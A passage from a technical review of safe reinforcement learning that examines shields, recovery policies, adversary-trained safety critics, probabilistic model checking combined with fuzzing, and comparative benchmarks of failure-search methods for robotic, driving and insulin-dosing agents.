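An agent that trains behind a shield may come to depend on it. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a two-player version of Snake, in which each player steers a snake along corridors to collect apples without hitting the other snake or itself. The shield calculates the risks for the next junction while the snake is still on its way there, instead of calculating every risk in advance. Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second, but the time grew exponentially with the number of steps.

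They trained one agent without a shield and three with one. Two of the three shielded agents also received a penalty of 100 points each time the shield blocked an action. The table shows how many of 1,000 games each agent then won.

| Training | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalty | 776 | 919 |
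| Lenient shield with penalty | 741 | 925 |

With the shield in place, all four agents did about equally well and none lost through a collision. Without it, the agent that had trained unshielded won the most games and had the fewest collisions. The agents trained with a shield probably lacked examples of dangerous moves, which is the reason Lim, Jeong and Lee gave for agents that train only inside a safe set. The penalties helped, but not enough. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues suggest that this is because a penalised move might lead to a collision only several steps later, which makes the actual danger harder to learn.

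The unshielded agent learned to avoid collisions by colliding many times, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real road. The experiment also used only one game. Still, it suggests that an agent and its shield are poor backups for each other if the agent has always trained behind the shield. If the shield's model is wrong about a situation, the agent probably hasn't learned to handle it. Searching for failures with the shield switched off would show how much the agent depends on it.

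### Learning the shield

When developers can't write down a model of the environment, they can learn one from data. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, build a model from the agent's recorded episodes, compute a shield from it, let the shielded agent collect more episodes, and repeat. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach. It uses deliberately pessimistic probability estimates and, by default, updates the shield every 1,000 episodes.

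In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, He, León and Belardinelli (2021) build a shield for agents that see images. They train a neural network to predict what will happen next. The shield uses this network to simulate several futures and intervenes if too many contain a violation. It has no formal guarantee, and early in training it can mistake safe states for unsafe ones and vice versa. If it labelled every state unsafe, the agent could not explore and the network could not improve, so they leave the shield off until the network's predictions stop improving quickly.

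A shield that simulates the future can still miss a danger just beyond the last simulated step. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, illustrate this with a robot that looks two steps ahead and gets onto a conveyor belt leading to a pool of acid. By the time the acid is two steps away, the robot can no longer get off. They add a safety critic, the kind of learned cost estimate that Liu and colleagues used in their attacks, to estimate the cost of everything after the last simulated step. The robot can then learn that the belt itself is dangerous.

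They also calculate how many futures the shield has to simulate. To estimate the probability of a violation to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of a larger error, it needs at least

m = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

futures. For an error of 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, this gives 738. The formula assumes that the predictions follow the true dynamics, so more simulation does not correct a mistaken network.

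A safety critic can also work without a model. The forerunner of this approach is *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), which uses a task policy to pursue only the reward and a recovery policy to lead the agent back to safety. Before task training begins, a safety critic learns from existing recordings that include violations. When it predicts that the task policy's next action is too risky, the recovery policy takes over. In six simulated tasks, the method traded off successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than five earlier methods that pursued reward and safety with a single policy. On a physical robot, it was three times more efficient.

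The cost of this convenience is the proof. The shield is only as good as the critic, and the critic knows only the kinds of violation in its data. Later work recovers some of the guarantee by adding assumptions:

- *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) proves safety for any task policy, but assumes that the developer already has a simple backup controller and a region in which it is known to be safe.
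- *ProSh* (2025) gives a safety guarantee that depends on the error of its critic.
- *RECREG* (2026) includes safety in the training of the task policy as well, which matters when the task rewards risky behaviour.

### Using an adversary's critic as the shield

Recordings of violations are scarce for the same reason that failures are hard to find. Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani (2023), in *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, get their data by training an adversary to cause violations. This adversary takes full control of the agent's body, so it works out how to crash the car rather than how to make a given driver crash it. Their method, AdvEx-RL, has four steps:

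1. Train the adversary to collect as much safety cost as possible. It maximises the expected total of c(s, a) + αH, where c is the cost of a step, H is the entropy of the adversary's choice of action, which is higher the more random the choice is, and α sets how much randomness counts.
2. Keep the critic that the adversary learned along the way. For each state and action, it predicts the cost to come if the adversary is in control from the next step onwards.
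3. Train a safety policy to behave as differently from the adversary as possible, while also avoiding actions with a high predicted cost.
4. Run the agent with its ordinary task policy. Whenever the critic's prediction for the chosen action exceeds a threshold, use the safety policy's action instead.

In step 3, the safety policy trains on states from episodes generated by the adversary, the task policy or random actions. This gives it practice at recovering from dangerous states that it would not reach by itself. The task policy needs no changes, so the same shield can protect several agents in the same environment.

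The critic measures something different from the risk in a model-based shield, which is calculated as if the agent acts safely from the next step onwards. The table compares the two for the original ledge, without the dash. The adversary always steps outward, a fall counts as 1, and each step of delay reduces that value by 10%. The comparison omits the entropy bonus.

| Cell and action | Risk if the robot then acts safely | Cost if the adversary then takes over |
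|---|---|---|
| Cell 2, inward | 0.12% | 0.07 |
| Cell 2, outward | 1.2% | 0.73 |
| Cell 3, inward | 1.2% | 0.67 |
| Cell 3, outward | 11% | 0.81 |
| Cell 4, inward | 11% | 0.75 |
| Cell 4, outward | 100% | 0.90 |

The adversary's critic mainly measures how soon an adversary could cause a fall. It scores an outward step in cell 2 and an inward step in cell 4 as almost equally bad, although the second is nine times as risky. This does little harm if the developer picks a suitable threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the shield blocks every outward step. It also blocks the inward step in cell 4, but a good safety policy would then take that same step. The shield also corrects the faulty policy that always tries to step outward, which the 5% threshold could not correct. A threshold of 0.95 would block nothing. Rahman and colleagues chose the threshold separately for each environment by testing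 how sensitive the results were to it.

### Tests under attack and in changed conditions

Rahman and colleagues tested AdvEx-RL mainly on three simulated navigation tasks, in which the agent must reach a goal without hitting walls or obstacles. They compared it with seven alternatives: an agent with no safety measures, one penalized for violations, four that combine reward and safety during training, and a version of Recovery RL. They attacked each agent by replacing some of its actions with random ones or, in the stronger alternative-adversarial-action attack, with an adversary's. In one task, they also varied the dynamics, such as air resistance and noise, ten times as much as in training.

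The alternatives did well in undisturbed episodes, but most got much worse as the share of replaced actions rose, especially under the adversarial attack. AdvEx-RL also got worse when the dynamics changed, but less so, and its safety score stayed above 75%. Recovery RL came second at high attack rates, which Rahman and colleagues attribute to the recorded violations in its training data.

An episode's safety score is the share of its maximum length that passes before a violation, or 100% if there is none. A score of 75% therefore does not necessarily mean a 25% probability of failure. An agent that always crashes three quarters of the way through would score 75%, and so would one that crashes immediately in a quarter of its episodes. The comparison also somewhat favours AdvEx-RL, because it was the only method that had trained with an adversary. A harder test would be to train a new adversary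 against the finished agent and its shield, since this approach revealed weaknesses in the retrained humanoid runner and the later versions of KataGo.

A shield's protection also depends on where an attack intervenes. The shield can block a harmful action if the attack changes the action before the shield checks it, but if the attack acts on the motors directly, the shield can only respond at the next step.

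Two policies that take turns can deadlock if the task policy keeps heading for a dangerous spot and the safety policy keeps leading the agent away. Rahman and colleagues looked for such cycles in 100,000 test episodes, checking 20 steps ahead, and found none. They add that a deadlock can be a safe temporary outcome for an expensive robot if someone can rescue it. The shuttling robot on the ledge shows that a deadlock is not always safe.

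### Is the opposite of dangerous safe?

AdvEx-RL rests on a theorem that the probability of a violation can be reduced by making a policy diverge further from the adversary. Rahman and colleagues measure divergence in a given state as the average of

log [π_safe(a | s) / π_adv(a | s)]

over the actions a that the safety policy takes, where π_safe and π_adv are the two policies' probabilities of choosing a. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is large when the safety policy often does things that the adversary rarely does.

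The theorem cannot hold in general. Suppose a robot is one step from the end of a narrow bridge, with a drop on either side, and the adversary always goes left. A policy that always goes right diverges from the adversary as much as possible, but it falls. Going straight ahead is safe and diverges just as much, so the divergence cannot distinguish the two. The example meets the theorem's assumptions that dangerous moves are possible next to unsafe states, that the adversary has explored enough and is optimal, and that a safe action always exists. Always going left is optimal for the adversary if both drops are equally bad.

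The proof shows that a policy becomes more dangerous as it comes to resemble the adversary, but its conclusion that a policy becomes safer as it moves away doesn't follow. A policy can differ from the adversary in many ways, and only some of them are safe. Rearranging one of the proof's inequalities gives an upper limit on a policy's expected cost that rises with its divergence from the adversary, so the inequality allows a very different policy to be very dangerous.

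Two features of AdvEx-RL partly make up for this. The first is the entropy bonus. An adversary that earns extra for being unpredictable will use both sides of the bridge, so a policy that diverges from it has to avoid both. The second is the cost term in the final objective, which is to maximise the average of

log π_safe(a | s) − log π_adv(a | s) − Q(s, a),

where Q is a prediction of future cost based on the adversary's critic. (The formula in the paper adds log π_adv instead of subtracting it, which would reward the safety policy for imitating the adversary. The text describes the opposite, so this is probably a misprint.)

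The table shows the scores for two adversaries on the bridge. The first nearly always goes left. The second is the best policy under the entropy bonus with α = 0.2, which chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(cost/α). The scores are for a safety policy that always takes the action being scored, so log π_safe is zero.

| | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 | 0 | 1 |
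| **Nearly fixed adversary:** probability | 98% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Divergence | 0.02 | 4.20 | 5.30 |
| Divergence minus cost | −0.98 | 4.20 | 4.30 |
| **Adversary with entropy bonus:** probability | 49.8% | 0.3% | 49.8% |
| Divergence | 0.70 | 5.70 | 0.70 |
| Divergence minus cost | −0.30 | 5.70 | −0.30 |

With the entropy bonus, going straight scores much higher than going right, even without the cost term. Against the nearly fixed adversary, the cost term narrows the gap between right and straight from 1.10 to 0.10, but going right still scores higher and the robot falls. A larger cost for falling would reverse this, so the outcome depends on how the developer scales the costs. The entropy bonus helps less in the middle of a long bridge, where the adversary loses little by going straight now and falling off a few steps later. The adversary therefore goes straight more often, and the divergence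 becomes a weaker guide.

### If the adversary has not explored enough

Both remedies fail if the adversary never discovered the drop on the right. Its critic may then predict a cost below the threshold for going right, so the shield won't stop the task policy from going that way. The safety policy will also prefer the right, because the adversary avoids it.

Such gaps are likely because the adversary needs only one reliable method, a point KataGo's developer made about the cyclic attacks. The entropy bonus encourages the adversary to vary its actions but does not ensure that the adversary visits the whole environment. In AdvEx-RL's tasks, an episode ends at the first violation, so an adversary that learns to hit the nearest wall within a few steps will rarely reach the obstacles near the goal, where the task policy spends part of every successful episode. Starting some of the adversary's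 episodes from states that the task policy visits would give the critic experience of those places too.

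## Combining model checking with adversarial search

An adversarial search covers only the episodes it runs, so it misses any unsafe state that those episodes don't reach. Model checking covers every episode its model allows, but the model may be wrong or incomplete. Several methods therefore use a model to decide where to search, and also look for failures that the model leaves out.

### How probabilistic model checking works

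Probabilistic model checking calculates the probability that a system meets a stated requirement, given a finite model of the system. For an agent with a fixed policy, the model lists the states, the probability of each move between them, and which states are unsafe. A typical requirement is

P≤0.01 [ F≤100 unsafe ],

which means that the agent reaches an unsafe state within 100 steps with probability at most 0.01. Programs such as PRISM and Storm check it one step at a time. Let hₙ(s) be the probability of reaching an unsafe state from s within n steps. This is 1 if s is itself unsafe. For any other state, h₀(s) = 0 and

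hₙ(s) = Σₛ′ P(s, s′) hₙ₋₁(s′).

The program calculates h₁ for every state, uses the results to calculate h₂, and continues up to h₁₀₀.

When the faulty policy starts in cell 2 of the ledge, the quickest fall takes four steps: two slips, a step outward onto the gravel and the slide to the ground. This sequence has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the policy would just meet the requirement if the limit were four steps. With six steps, the robot can also slip once, recover, and then fall, which adds 0.0009. Over 100 steps the total is 0.01099, and the policy fails. The careful policy passes with 0.0012. Random testing from cell 2 would need tens of thousands of episodes to distinguish 1.1% from 1%.

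The example also shows that one trajectory is usually not a counterexample to a probabilistic requirement. The probability of the four-step fall alone does not exceed the limit, but the combined probability of the four-step and six-step falls does. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) describes how to extract a small part of a learned model that is enough to violate the requirement. The agent then practises in that part before it continues exploring. In preliminary experiments, this reduced violations during exploration by an average of 40.3% compared with standard algorithms.

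An agent controlled by a neural network usually has far too many states to list. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), the most mature tools check single decisions instead. They try to prove that no input close to a given state makes the policy choose an unsafe action. On the ledge, such a tool could catch the outward step in cell 4, but it would not calculate how often the robot gets there. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calculates the probability of failure over several steps. It groups the states of a continuous model so that the result may be too high but never too low.

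### Letting the model choose the tests

If developers have an accurate model of the environment, they can use it to work out which of the agent's decisions matter most. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, begin as if they knew nothing about the policy and calculate two estimates for every state. The optimistic estimate is the probability of staying safe if the policy makes the best choice wherever they have not yet tested it. The pessimistic estimate assumes the worst choice. They then repeat four steps:

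1. Rank the states by how much the choice of action there can change the optimistic estimate.
2. Look up the policy's action in the highest-ranked states.
3. Delete the other actions in those states from the model and recalculate both estimates.
4. Mark a state as safe if its pessimistic estimate meets the requirement, and as a failure if even its optimistic estimate falls short.

Suppose the robot on the ledge may have at most a 1% chance of falling from cell 2. Stepping outward instead of inward raises the lowest achievable risk by 1 percentage point in cell 2, 10 points in cell 3 and 89 points in cell 4, so the search checks cell 4 first. The faulty policy steps outward there, and even if it chose perfectly everywhere else, its risk from cell 2 would be 1.1%, so one look-up is enough to reject it. The careful policy needs three look-ups because the search must also check cell 2, where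 a robot that stepped outward would never reach the door.

The ranking also changes as results come in. Once the tester knows about the outward step in cell 4, the difference between the two actions in cell 3 rises from 10 points to 89. Testing therefore works backwards from a dangerous decision to the decisions that lead to it.

Pranger and colleagues point out that fuzzing gives no assurance of safety when its tests pass, whereas their pessimistic estimate can prove a policy safe without testing it in every state. The proof holds only for the model, which must be finite, and for policies that always choose the same action in the same state. For very large models, they group similar states, test a fraction of each group and apply the results to the rest. This saves time but can miss unsafe decisions in untested states.

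### A graph built from recordings

Developers who have no model can try to extract one from the agent's behaviour. In *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*, Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) did this for an agent that had to cross a six-by-six grid while a trained adversary tried to collide with it. They built a Markov chain from the agent's learned action values and checked it with PRISM. In three of four scenarios, the agent's probability of reaching its goal was zero.

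In one of those three, however, the agent had almost stopped colliding, but it avoided the adversary so cautiously that it never reached the goal. The team had measured safety by whether the agent reached it, so the check gave this agent the same score as one that kept crashing.

A hybrid method published in 2025 also checks a model built from recordings, but adds a search for failures that the recordings lack:

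1. Sort the recorded states into groups of similar ones and draw a graph with one node per group. Each arrow between nodes shows how often the agent moved that way. A tool called CAPS does this and gives each node a description that people can read.
2. Train a safety critic on the recordings to predict the future cost of the agent's actions. Mark a node as unsafe if its predicted cost is above a threshold.
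3. Use Storm to check a requirement such as "the agent reaches its goal without entering an unsafe node with probability at least 0.95". If the graph violates it, Storm returns a path that leads to an unsafe node.
4. If Storm finds no violation, choose the recorded states with the highest risk and run the agent from each.
5. At every step, compare the outputs of five networks trained on the recordings. Close agreement suggests that the recordings cover the situation well, so alter the state to make it less familiar.
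6. If the critic's score exceeds a threshold, flag a violation and end the episode. Otherwise, carry out the agent's action and continue.

The alterations in step 5 push the state towards regions where the agent's forecast of future reward doesn't match well with what comes next. This mismatch is often a sign that the agent has little experience there.

A violation found by Storm does not prove that the policy is unsafe, although the method treats it as certain proof, because grouping states can create routes that do not exist. Suppose a wall divides a room into north and south sides. In one recording, a robot goes from the hall to the north side, and in another, it goes from the south side down to the cellar. If the graph has a single node for the room, it contains a route from the hall to the cellar that no robot can take.

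The grouping can also misrepresent the agent's choices. The graph preserved the agent's action in 83% of the nodes in one task, but only 51% and 37% in the other two. CAPS still did better than k-means, a standard way of grouping data, which preserved the action in 60%, 36% and 25% of the nodes. With the k-means graphs, Storm found only two violations in the first task and none in the others.

### What the search added

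The developers tested the method on three tasks. In Maze and Navigation2, the agent had to reach a goal without hitting walls or obstacles. In the third, the agent chose insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes and had to keep blood glucose between 65 and 105 mg/dL for 24 hours. Each search was limited to 100 episodes. The developers ran the search even when Storm had already found violations, to compare the two.

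Storm found between 5 and 11 violations per task, while the search found 94 in Maze and 86 in Navigation2. These numbers are not directly comparable, because Storm counts paths through a graph and the search counts flagged episodes. The search also started from the riskiest recorded states, so 94 violations in 100 episodes does not mean the agent fails 94% of the time.

A rival fuzzer, DRLFuzz, follows estimated risk and ignores how well the recordings cover a state. It did better in several respects:

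- It found 100 violations in insulin dosing, the most of any method.
- Its violations were about twice as varied in Maze and Navigation2, judged by the average distance between them. In insulin dosing, those of the hybrid search were about twice as varied.
- It was the fastest method overall, taking 2.5 seconds in Navigation2 and 22 seconds in insulin dosing. Both methods needed only one or two episodes to flag a first violation.

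The developers then added a shield like the one in AdvEx-RL, which hands control to a safety policy when the critic's score is too high. They rebuilt the graph from the shielded agent's behaviour and repeated both tests in the two navigation tasks.

| Task | Storm, with shield | Search, no shield | Search, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0 | 94 | 63 |
| Navigation2 | 0 | 86 | 57 |

A developer who relied on Storm alone would have concluded that the shield had solved the problem. But the search still flagged about two thirds as many violations as it had without the shield, which is a good reason to keep testing after a clean result from a graph. Because the search starts where the risk is highest, some of the remaining cases may be bad states, where no shield could have helped.

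The critic can also make the opposite error and miss a real danger. Because the same critic marks the nodes in the graph, chooses the starting states, flags the violations and triggers the shield, that danger can go undetected at all four steps. The robot experiments by He et al. had the same weakness.

### What counts as a violation

The published algorithm records a violation when the critic's score is above a threshold, whether or not the agent has collided with anything. The episode ends at that point, so the search can't show whether the agent would have recovered. Suppose a perfect critic scores the careful robot on the ledge and the threshold is 10%. The search flags a violation as soon as the robot stands in cell 4, where its risk is 11%, although it would have reached the door safely in 89% of cases. The violations counted for Maze and Navigation2 may still be real collisions, since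 the simulators report those immediately, but the algorithm does not require a collision to count a violation.

Altering a state can also make it unrealistic. In insulin dosing, a state includes present and past glucose levels, recent meals and the food still in the gut, and changing them separately can produce a combination that no patient could have. The flagged cases lay at an average distance of more than 49 from the recordings, and 534 when the search could alter each state up to 20 times, compared with 5.8 for DRLFuzz. The developers take the larger distances as a sign that their search finds new kinds of failure. But the distance they use is normally measured in standard deviations, and a state hundreds of standard deviations from anything on record may well be impossible.

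The algorithm also lacks a step that sets the simulator to the altered state. Without this step, the agent chooses its action for the altered state, but the simulator carries it out in the unaltered one. The search would then resemble an attack on the agent's observations, with no limit on how far they may differ from the true state.

A replay would settle most of these doubts. A tester could start from an ordinary state, use only permitted disturbances to bring the agent to the flagged state, and count a failure only if the agent then causes an actual violation.

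### The claimed guarantee

The developers also claim a guarantee. They state that the probability of any violation remaining undetected by both Storm and the search is at most δ. Their proof has three premises:

- Every unsafe trajectory either appears in the graph or begins in a node marked as high-risk.
- The critic's prediction is within ε of the true future cost for every state and action.
- The five networks disagree about unfamiliar combinations of state and action, except with probability δ.

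Accepting the first premise means accepting most of the conclusion. If it holds, no failure can lie outside the graph, yet the search is needed because recordings may omit dangerous moves. If someone records 500 episodes of the careful robot starting in cell 2, there is a 54% chance that it never falls in any of them. The graph then has no arrow to the gravel, and Storm calculates the probability of a fall as exactly zero. The premise is false in this case, but the developer can't tell that from the graph.

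The proof uses the five networks only in a separate case, for trajectories that begin outside the graph. But the first premise rules out such trajectories, so the networks are needed only if that premise is false, in which case the rest of the proof fails.

The second premise would make much of the search unnecessary. A critic accurate to a tenth of a percentage point everywhere could distinguish a 0.12% chance of falling from a 1.1% chance without testing. In practice, the critic is trained on the same incomplete recordings as the graph, so it is least reliable where the search most depends on it. The bound also does not include ε. If ε were as large as the highest possible cost, even a critic that gave every state the same score would satisfy the premise, and the claimed bound would still be δ.

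The third premise is easier to believe, but networks trained on the same data can agree without good reason outside that data. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Prashant and Easwaran describe a related problem: safety bounds calculated from sampled trajectories loosen when the agent reaches poorly explored states. It is also unclear whether δ applies to each unfamiliar situation or to all of them together. If the networks have a 5% chance of overlooking each of 20 independent dangers, the chance of overlooking at least one is 64%.

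The proof also doesn't account for the search budget. The networks can recognise an unfamiliar region only if the search reaches it, and all 100 episodes start from recorded states. In a continuous environment, if a patch of starting positions leads to crashes, there are infinitely many unsafe trajectories. The search can flag at most one per episode, so the guarantee can't be literally true in that case.

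A more modest aim would be to find at least one failure in every dangerous region. Even if all 100 episodes started in the same region, the search would have a 95% chance of seeing a failure only if the agent failed there at least 3% of the time. If the search divided its episodes equally among 20 regions, each region would get five, and the agent would have to fail in a region 45% of the time for the search to have the same chance of seeing a failure there.

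Wu and colleagues prove that an agent is safe for a limited number of steps. For each observation, they calculate a set that includes every action a permitted sensor error could make the agent choose. They simulate every action in the set and repeat the calculation from each new state. If no branch reaches an unsafe state, the agent is safe from that starting state for the number of steps searched. The method requires a simulator that can start from any state and in which the same action from the same state always has the same result. It can also take a lot of computing, because with two possible actions at every step, there are more than a million branches after 20 steps.

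### Learning a model and testing the real system

Xie, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Mosaic*, also use a model learned from recordings in their search, but they count a failure only if it occurs in the full simulator. They tested nine neural-network controllers, five of them trained by reinforcement learning. The controllers ran a car's cruise control, an engine's fuel supply or a chemical reactor.

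To build each model, they recorded 20,000 runs with random inputs, compressed every state to three numbers and divided the range of each number into ten intervals. They marked a cell of this grid as dangerous if any recorded state in it broke the requirement or came close to breaking it, and then divided cells that contained both safe and unsafe states.

The search tries a series of inputs in the simulator and stops if the robustness score is negative. If the run is safe, PRISM uses the learned model to check whether the system, starting from its state five seconds into the run, had more than an 80% chance of reaching a dangerous cell within ten steps. If so, the search keeps those inputs as a starting point for hill climbing.

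Xie and colleagues ran 30 searches with each method on 16 combinations of controller and requirement, and report that Mosaic did best on 13. The table adds up the successes for 12 of these, which cover all the cruise-control problems and two of the fuel-control ones.

| Method | Successful searches out of 360 |
|---|---|
| Random inputs | 38 |
| Breach, an established falsifier | 99 |
| Mosaic with random starting points instead of model checking | 141 |
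| Mosaic | 171 |

Model checking helps less than Mosaic's lead over Breach suggests. The version of Mosaic with random starting points beat the full method on two problems, by 9 successes to 4 and by 19 to 12. Three of the full method's other results look like copying errors, because their average times and numbers of simulations are identical to those of the random version on a different requirement. Without those three problems, the full method leads the random version by only 135 to 120 out of 270, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Much of the improvement over Breach therefore seems to come from restarting the hill climbing in new places.

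On average, the learned models also gave the wrong safety label to 14% of the states in cruise control, but to less than 0.1% in the other two systems. Such a mistake can add a false violation to the hybrid method's count, but in Mosaic it can only waste time, because the simulator must confirm each violation.

Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga (2023), in *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning*, go further by correcting the model when it disagrees with the real system. Their method, ProbBBC, learns a Markov decision process by feeding inputs to the system and recording its responses. A model checker then finds the strategy for choosing inputs that is most likely to cause a failure in the model. ProbBBC tries this strategy many times on the real system and uses a statistical test to compare the system's failure rate with the model's.

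If, for example, the model predicts a communication error in 30% of runs but the real device has one in only 10%, ProbBBC looks for a sequence of inputs and responses that reveals the difference, adds it to the data and learns a new model. *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (2023) uses a similar cycle for environments with continuous states, with model checking helping to choose which trajectories to collect next.

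When the predicted and observed rates agree, ProbBBC compares the model and the real system on random inputs, and stops if it finds no difference. Like any random testing, this final check can miss a failure that needs a rare sequence of inputs.

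## How search methods are measured and compared

Most of the search methods described so far did well in their developers' experiments. Those experiments used different agents, budgets and definitions of success, and many left out random testing, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. Two studies from the summer of 2026 compared several fuzzing methods directly. Kang and colleagues reported that MDPFuzz, which mutates starting conditions and keeps those that lower the agent's reward, found the most crashes on every task. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin and colleagues found that on one task MDPFuzz needed almost five times as many tests as random testing to find a single failure. Both results can be right, because the number of crashes found and the number of tests needed to find one failure are different measures.

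### What each score leaves out

| Measure | What earns a good score | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tests to first failure | Finding any failure quickly | Everything after that failure |
| Distinct failures in a fixed time | Running many tests, and choosing them well | Whether the failures share a cause |
| Failures per test | Choosing tests well | The time spent choosing them |
| Variety of starting conditions | Failures from many different situations | Whether the agent goes wrong in different ways |
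| Variety of behaviours | Many ways of going wrong | How often each occurs in ordinary use |
| Usefulness for repair | Failures that make a retrained agent safer | How much of the gain is due to the retraining method |

A search can be slow to find its first failure but still find many failures in total. Suppose an agent fails in 0.2% of random tests. Random testing then needs 500 tests on average to find a failure, and finds about 800 failures in 400,000 tests. A mutation-based search might need 2,000 tests, four times as many, to find its first failure, but then find another in one of every 20 tests by making small changes to the first. After 400,000 tests, it would have found nearly 20,000 failures, about 25 times as many as random testing, though all of them may stem from one fault.

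Kang and colleagues measured the variety of failures with a method from Bartlett and colleagues. A program compresses the description of each failure to a few numbers and sorts the failures into groups, and the score is the number of groups. The program uses more groups only if doing so improves a measure of their separation by at least 20%. Biagiola and Tonella also calculate entropy, which measures how evenly the failures are spread over the groups. A search with 98 failures in one group and one in each of two others has an entropy of 0.11, while a search that divides its failures equally among three groups has an entropy of 1.10, though both score three.

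### Twelve hours on three tasks

Kang and colleagues ran random testing and five fuzzing methods for 12 hours each on three tasks, and repeated every experiment five times. The tasks were Mountain Car, a two-legged walker on rough ground, and driving in CARLA, a detailed simulator of city traffic. In 1,000 random tests, the three agents had failed 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of the time.

A crash counted only if a second, separately trained policy completed the task from the same start. These second policies never failed in random tests in Mountain Car and the walker task, but the one in CARLA failed in 2.5% of them. The rule therefore probably discarded some CARLA crashes that a better driver could have avoided. A search that favors the hardest traffic would have the most crashes discarded.

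The table gives averages over the five runs.

| Method | Mountain Car, crashes | Walker, tests | Walker, crashes | Walker, crashes per 100 tests | CARLA, crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 444,764 | 8,026 | 1.8 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 359,301 | 11,945 | 3.3 | 291 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 87,379 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 140 |
| Diffusion model | 1,210 | 100,906 | 1,050 | 1.0 | 188 |
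| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 7,413 | 97 | 1.3 | 77 |
| Quality-diversity search | 5,455 | 131,919 | 7,330 | 5.6 | 195 |

Random testing came second on two of the three tasks, ahead of four methods designed to improve on it. MDPFuzz beat it by only 2% in Mountain Car, which is about as large as the variation between runs. In CARLA, MDPFuzz led by 85%, but the true margin is uncertain because there were only five runs and the standard deviation of MDPFuzz's count was 55% of the mean. The walker gives the clearest evidence that guidance helped, since MDPFuzz ran fewer tests than random testing but found 49% more crashes.

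Random testing found 8,026 crashes on the walker and SeqDivFuzz found 97, mostly because random testing ran 60 times as many tests. Each random test was about 1.4 times as likely to cause a crash. SeqDivFuzz ran fewer tests because it spends much of its time comparing runs, and because it discards seeds so readily that it ran out within eight hours and stopped early. CureFuzz also discards seeds. It found exactly 1,000 crashes on the walker in every run, which is also the number of seeds it started with, so its rules for handling seeds probably determined the total.

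The ranking would change if each test took much longer. A walker episode took about a tenth of a second in the simulator, which favors methods that spend little time between tests. With a physical robot, a developer might run only 1,000 tests. At the average rates in the table, quality-diversity search would find 56 crashes in those tests, MDPFuzz 33 and random testing 18. In CARLA, an episode took about 18 seconds, so all six methods ran similar numbers of tests, between 1,909 and 2,380. MDPFuzz caused a crash in 15% of its CARLA tests and random testing in 7%.

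A different time limit could also change how the methods rank. Kang and colleagues plotted the crashes each method found over time and measured the area under the curve, which is larger when crashes are found earlier. On the walker, quality-diversity search had a larger area than random testing (54,275 compared with 48,439) but ended with fewer crashes, so it must have been ahead for part of the 12 hours and then been overtaken.

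Kang and colleagues also report the average number of mutations leading to each crash. In Mountain Car, this was about one for MDPFuzz, even though MDPFuzz ran 76 tests for every crash it found. The average apparently excludes mutations that didn't lead to a crash, so it is a poor measure of how much testing a search requires.

### How varied the crashes were

The next table gives the average number of groups. In Mountain Car, the crashes of every method fell into just two groups of behaviour.

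| Method | Walker, starting conditions | Walker, behaviours | CARLA, starting conditions | CARLA, behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| Diffusion model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| Quality-diversity search | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

In CARLA, MDPFuzz found the most crashes but the fewest kinds of crash. Its 291 crashes fell into two groups of behaviour, while the 157 from random testing fell into about six. A developer looking for faults to fix might prefer the results from random testing.

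Kang and colleagues recommend SeqDivFuzz for developers who want behaviourally distinct crashes, but on the walker its crashes fell into only two groups of behaviour, compared with 16 for quality-diversity search. SeqDivFuzz's crashes came from eight groups of starting conditions and quality-diversity search's from two, so more varied starting conditions do not necessarily lead to more varied mistakes.

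A score of 2.0 should be interpreted with care because it is the lowest this way of choosing the number of groups can give. Random testing scores 2.0 for starting conditions in all three tasks, even though it spreads its tests over the whole range, probably because evenly spread points don't form separate groups. Lin and colleagues instead measured the distance between neighbouring tests, using all tests, including those the agent passed. They found random testing more varied than every method except their own Prior Random Testing. Random tests can therefore appear to have the least variety in one study and nearly the most in the other.

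The small overlap between the crash-causing starts that different methods find is also a weaker reason to combine the methods than it seems. If only exact matches count, even two runs of random testing would share almost no starts on the walker, because each start consists of 15 numbers. Comparing groups of similar behaviour would better show whether two methods find different faults.

### Retraining on the crashes

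To see whether the crashes were useful, Kang and colleagues retrained the walker on the crashes each method found. The training data contained 10,000 steps from crashes and 90,000 from ordinary episodes. Each crash step was ten times as likely to be drawn as an ordinary one, so about half of the steps drawn in training came from crashes. They then ran all six methods again for 12 hours each on every retrained agent.

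The failure rate in the table was measured on the same 1,000 random starts on which the original agent failed 1.6% of the time. The last column shows how many of the other five methods found more crashes in the retrained agent than in the original.

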